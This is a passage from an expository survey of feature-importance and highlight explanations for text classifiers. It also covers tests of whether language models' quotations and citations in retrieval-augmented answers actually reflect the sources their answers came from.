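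*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token. That token appeared when the model was trained to fill in missing words, but never with a sentiment label. The model's label for it would therefore depend largely on the starting parameters and training settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations that rely on such outputs socially misaligned, a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

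They also tested the remedy by training models on batches that contained both the original texts and copies that kept a random 5 to 50 percent of the words. When random words were removed from test texts, these models were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary ones. Before this training, the method of hiding words mattered a good deal. On short film reviews, replacing word vectors with zeros, which is the literal meaning of the formula h ⊙ x, lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting mask tokens did. After the training, most of the differences between hiding methods disappeared.

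Training the predictor to handle highlighted texts lowered its accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The claim that accuracy cannot fall therefore holds only for the explanation step, once the predictor exists. Preparing the predictor for highlighted texts may lower accuracy slightly, but the loss is still small compared with those of most select-predict models.

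The training also made it harder to find words that suffice. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues tried random highlights and kept the best. These left ordinary models 1.54 points more confident than the full text did, but left the retrained models 15.38 points less confident. At least some of the highlights found with ordinary models had apparently seemed sufficient because those models behaved erratically on strange inputs. Sufficiency changed little on the other datasets, and Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random starting point.

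Zheng and colleagues also object to the order itself. They want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers everything relevant before the predictor weighs the evidence for each label. A selector that is given the label first will leave out "The plot is thin" when that label is favourable. Using random highlights in training does not answer this objection, which is about the highlight's purpose. Predict-select-verify is therefore unsuitable for producing a balanced summary, though contrastive highlights let a user make the case for another label.

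In another respect, the reversed order suits their argument better than they acknowledge. The search for the shortest extension follows a rule that anyone can read, so it meets their demand for a selector that people can understand.

### Searching for sufficient words

When many highlights pass, one option is to show several of them. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, start with the full text and repeatedly hide the word whose loss lowers the model's output least. Once every word is hidden, they restore them in reverse order until the output reaches a chosen threshold. The restored words form a sufficient input subset. They then set this subset aside and search the remaining words for another, repeating until the words left no longer support the decision.

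For 20 words, the first round of hiding takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs of the model, compared with over a million for brute force. Unlike brute force, however, this method may miss a smaller sufficient subset elsewhere. It guarantees only that removing any single word from a subset makes that subset insufficient. Hiding all the subsets together always changes the decision, unless they cover the whole text.

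In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets that each led the model to predict a good aroma. Showing only one would have hidden the other two. In the review about Iran, the method would list both "Iran" and "disappointed" if either word alone could produce the unfavourable label, but it could still miss "Iran" if the name affected the label only in combination with "disappointed". The method also returns nothing when the model makes the same decision on an average, uninformative input, so it doesn't present a comma as the reason for a default label.

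Carter and colleagues compared two kinds of network trained on the same beer reviews. The subsets that sufficed for one network typically did not suffice for the other. Passing the check therefore shows only that a subset suffices for the predictor tested.

A different way to strengthen the check is to require more of the words that pass. Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency:

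| Kind | What replaces the hidden words | When the highlight is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One fixed filler, such as the mask token | The label stays the same with that filler |
| Probabilistic | Values drawn at random from a chosen distribution | The label stays the same with at least a chosen probability |
| Robust | Every value within a chosen range | The label never changes |

Predict-select-verify checks the selected words by replacing the rest of the text with a single baseline. The word "disappointed" in a review may therefore pass the check even if most natural ways of completing the review around it would change the label.

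La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) compute robust explanations for text in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. Their program finds the smallest set of words that, if kept unchanged, guarantees the label however the other words change within given limits. For example, the limits for a word might be a box around its nearest neighbours in word-vector space. Neural network verification software either proves that no change within the limits alters the label or finds one that does.

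The method can also start from an existing highlight and add the fewest words needed to make it robust. This resembles the search for h_c, except that the added words preserve a label instead of overturning the foil. Another option is to exclude certain words from the explanation. If no robust explanation exists without "Iran", then changing only "Iran", within its limits, can change the label. This would give a developer a direct test for the bias that the highlight "disappointed" concealed, provided the limits include suitable alternatives such as "Hawaii".

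The guarantee depends on those limits. If they are wide, the only robust explanation may be the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues found this for one short review even with fairly tight limits. They tested the method on texts of up to 100 words and on fully connected and convolutional networks, which are simpler than BERT.

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a label and a sufficient highlight together. The network reads the full text, and the program then runs it again with the unselected words replaced. Training minimises

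prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss

The faithfulness loss is low when the second run gives the same label as the first, and the size loss is lower for shorter highlights. The method can train for any of the three kinds of sufficiency. On image and language tasks, Bassan and colleagues report that the highlights are concise and faithful, that the method produces them much faster than search methods do, and that it predicts about as well as ordinary models. The search methods explained ordinary models in this comparison, so part of the difference may come from the retrained network being easier to explain.

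This training also brings back a risk that random highlights avoid. The network learns to reproduce its label from words it selected itself, and it does best when it selects as few as possible. It could therefore learn that a comma stands for "favourable", at least when a fixed filler replaces everything else. Such a code would not affect the original decision, but it would let an uninformative highlight pass the check. The self-training model of Brinner and Zarrieß avoids this risk. A low average loss also does not ensure that every highlight passes, so a developer who wants that guarantee has to check each text and search for another highlight when the check fails.

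## The same pipeline built from language models

A developer can now build a select-predict pipeline without training either module by calling a large language model twice. The first call copies out passages relevant to a question, and the second answers the question from those passages. Many systems instead use a single call, in which the model receives the documents and the question and returns an answer with quotations or numbered citations.

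In each case a reader sees an answer and some text that is supposed to support it. What that text shows about the answer depends on whether the answering step had access to anything else and whether the model chose the text before or after it answered.

### Extracting first, then answering from the extract

X stands for the documents, Z for the extract, Y for the answer, and K for what the language model learned in pre-training, its initial training on large amounts of text. The diagram leaves out the question, which normally goes to both calls.

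```
X ─────→ Z ─────→ Y
         ↑        ↑
         └── K ───┘
```

There is no direct arrow from X to Y, so the guarantee of the select-predict model still holds, and the second call cannot read the rest of the documents. But the first call can still work out an answer and choose passages to fit it, as a dominant selector does.

The arrow from K to Y matters more here than for a classifier. A film review classifier learns how words relate to labels, but a language model may have learned the answer to the question itself. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked to name the capital of Germany and receives a document saying "Berlin has the best night-life". If that sentence were the whole extract, the second call would probably still answer "Berlin", because the model could also use what it learned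 in training.

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) is an early system of this kind for reasoning problems. In one example, the context includes the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The selection call picks those two facts. The inference call receives them without the question and generates the conclusion that Emily is afraid of mice. The program adds each conclusion to the context and repeats the cycle for a fixed number of steps. The last conclusion is the answer.

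When the model could write its selection freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score every fact in the context and took the highest-scoring one, so the extract could contain only text already in the context. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), which builds on this system, keeps the restriction.

On ten reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model did more than twice as well with this method as without it, and better than a 280-billion-parameter model that answered directly. Hiding text usually lowers a classifier's accuracy somewhat. Here it probably helped because, as Creswell and colleagues also found, language models reason worse when given irrelevant facts along with relevant ones.

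The inference call doesn't receive the question, so the selection call largely determines the answer by choosing the facts. This makes it a dominant selector, but a fairly harmless one, since anyone can check that the conclusion follows from the two facts. Pre-trained knowledge also has little influence on this example, since the training data probably contained few texts in which wolves fear mice.

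Longer answers are harder to base solely on an extract. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) describes a system that summarises several documents or answers questions about them. It selects short spans of text, groups them into one cluster for each output sentence, and writes each sentence from its cluster. The spans in the cluster serve as that sentence's citations.

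Only the fine-tuned version of the system masks the unselected source text. Its writing model receives a cluster of spans, the sentences it has already written and, for question answering, the question. In the prompted version, Gemini receives source documents with markers around the selected spans, so it can also read the surrounding text. Human raters compared a prompted version with ALCE, a method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes.

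| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported by their citations (%) | Seconds needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ALCE | 89.3 | 47 |
| Summaries | Attribute First | 79.9 | 22 |
| Long answers | ALCE | 87.6 | 59 |
| Long answers | Attribute First | 94.4 | 35 |

The shorter citations roughly halved the checking time and also showed the effect of the missing mask. Of the 109 sentences that raters judged unsupported, about 42 percent had partial support. The missing details often appeared right beside the selected spans, so the model had evidently used text outside those spans.

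The fine-tuned version could not have taken details from neighbouring text, but an automatic checker found support for only 52.7 percent of the sentences in its long answers, compared with 78.7 percent for the prompted version that also worked step by step. Some of the unsupported material probably came from the model itself, though it's hard to tell how much because the fine-tuned model is small and the checker may misjudge sentence fragments.

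### Quoting and answering in a single context

A developer can also ask for the quotations and the answer in one call. If E stands for the quoted text and the model quotes first, the chain is

```
X ─────→ E ─────→ Y
│                 ↑
└─────────────────┘
```

Pre-trained knowledge still affects both E and Y. A mask would remove the lower arrow. Without one, the model can quote one sentence and base its answer on another, so a reader can no longer conclude that the unquoted text never reached the answering step.

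A developer can still guarantee that the quotations are genuine. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that restricts which words the model can choose while quoting. Between 98.1 and 100 percent of the quoted spans exactly matched a continuous passage in the source.

Ordinary prompting gives much weaker results. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) tested whether the evidence that models gave for facts in cyber threat reports appeared in the relevant part of the source. Under a strict matching rule, the evidence appeared there for 39.6 percent of GPT-6.1-Sol's extractions, 37.1 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and 23.5 percent of GLM-5.3-Flash's. Much of the mismatch arose because the models used the standard name of an attack technique where the report described it in ordinary language, so these figures don't measure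 how often the models invented evidence.

A genuine quotation may still have had no effect on the answer. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested a similar problem in legal reasoning in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They asked seven open models to name the authority they relied on and then give a verdict. In human rights cases, they kept the facts the same but changed the article of the European Convention at issue, for instance from Article 8 (private and family life) to Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).

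The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs. Changing it altered the verdict much less consistently:

| Task | Verdicts that changed, range across models (%) |
|---|---|
| Human rights cases and US Supreme Court topics | 30.0–76.7 |
| Confidentiality agreements | 43.3–50.0 |
| Choosing the holding of a precedent | 0.0–21.7 |

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In the precedent task, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of the case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the text around it, so keeping the same answer may have been reasonable. Some verdicts also changed for reasons unrelated to the authority. In the test with Articles 8 and 3, swapping the article changed 31.0 to 58.6 percent of verdicts, but just rewording the question changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent. The results are still good evidence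 that naming the right authority reveals little about whether the verdict depends on it.

### Citing after the answer

When a model answers first and then looks for sources, the chain has the same shape as predict-select-verify, without its check. With C for the citation,

```
X ─────→ Y
│        │
└──→ C ←─┘
```

The choice of citation cannot have influenced the answer. Some systems even lack the arrow from X to Y, because the model answers from memory and a search then finds documents that support the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause it. They therefore consider citations added in a separate later step "unfaithful to the model by design". This criticism is fair if a citation is supposed to show where an answer came from, but it doesn't apply if the developer presents the citation only as evidence for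 the reader to check.

Many citations written during the answer belong here too. A language model writes one token at a time, so a "[1]" that follows a claim comes too late to affect it. The cited document may have affected the claim, but the marker doesn't prove that it did.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to base its answers on documents. It predicts which documents to cite, writes an answer, and rewrites it with citations. They took short cited phrases such as "Emperor penguin", appended each to a passage that gave no evidence for the claim, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was one the model had earlier predicted to be relevant but not cited, and 55 percent when it was one the model had cited for something else. The model therefore seems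 to choose citations partly by matching words. This doesn't show that its answers came from memory, since it could take a fact from one passage and cite another that mentions the same name.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism behind citation in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one run into the other to see which changed its tendency to cite. For the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", activity at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, apparently because it encodes that the document contains the same name. Activity at the answer word was not among the strongest influences.

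Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90 percent of missing citations by amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This supports their view that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering. However, they studied a single model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produces answers, so the two processes may still overlap.

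### Removing a passage, or changing a fact in it

The missing check is to give the model only the cited passage and see whether it gives the same answer. This check is weak for a language model, because a model that can produce the answer without the passage may repeat it whatever the passage contains.

*ProvenAI* (2026) tests a source's influence differently, by removing the passage and checking whether the answer or the citations change. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have taken the fact from the passage the first time and relied on memory or a second passage once the first was gone. This is another pre-emptive chain, like the example in which the remote control would have opened the car if the key had not been used.

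Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this by making memory and the passages disagree. Their test has three steps:

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it followed the passages. If it gives the original value, it answered from memory.

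When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated that date. When they dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model wrote 1977, the correct year, but cited three of those passages. Abbas and colleagues ran the test on 800 questions per model. They discarded cases where the model gave neither value, or gave both without objecting to the source.

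| Model (billions of parameters) | Claims from memory (%) | Memory claims with a citation (%) | Passage-based claims with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The four larger models cited passages almost as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not help tell the two apart. The rate of claims from memory rose with size in the Qwen family, but Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size. None of these models is large by current standards, so the trend may not extend to the leading commercial models.

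The rates also depend on how far the false year is from the true one, which is 18 to 40 years in the table. With a difference of two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8.5 percent for the 14-billion one. With 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3 and 17.6 percent. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the best estimate. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen reported the false value, gave the one it had memorized, and wrote that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as passage-based.

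An earlier version of the test left the titles unedited, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. That mistake raised the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen from 8.2 to 18.7 percent. The corrected rates are far below the 57 percent that Wallat and colleagues found, but one experiment measures how often a model cites a passage that offers no support, and the other measures how often it answers without using the passages.

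This test shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages conflict, but they rarely conflict in ordinary use. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. In the original run, memory and passages gave the same value, so either could have produced the answer.

Tests that need less computation did worse. The usual way to check citations is to have another model judge whether a passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that these judgments were no better than chance at distinguishing claims made from memory from claims based on the passage. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Support checks therefore can't detect the problem in ordinary passages, which contain the same fact as the model's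 memory. In the experiment, though, the cited passages gave a different value from the claims made from memory, so the checking models also missed plain contradictions.

Scores based on removing one passage at a time were only slightly better than chance. The best signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages. But they mostly measured whether the model had memorized the fact, and even among the most suspicious claims, at most 45 percent came from memory.

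A tester can make the same kind of edit in the two-call pipeline by changing only the input to the second call. Suppose the city office uses two calls to decide housing appeals, and the extract from one letter reads "missed two appointments". The model cannot have learned in pre-training whether this tenant missed any, though it may have learned how such appeals usually end. The tester can change the extract to "missed no appointments" and run the second call again. If the model still rejects the appeal, something else is enough for a rejection. Because the mask hides the rest of the letter from the second call, the rejection must come from the rest of the extract, the instructions, or what the model learned in training.
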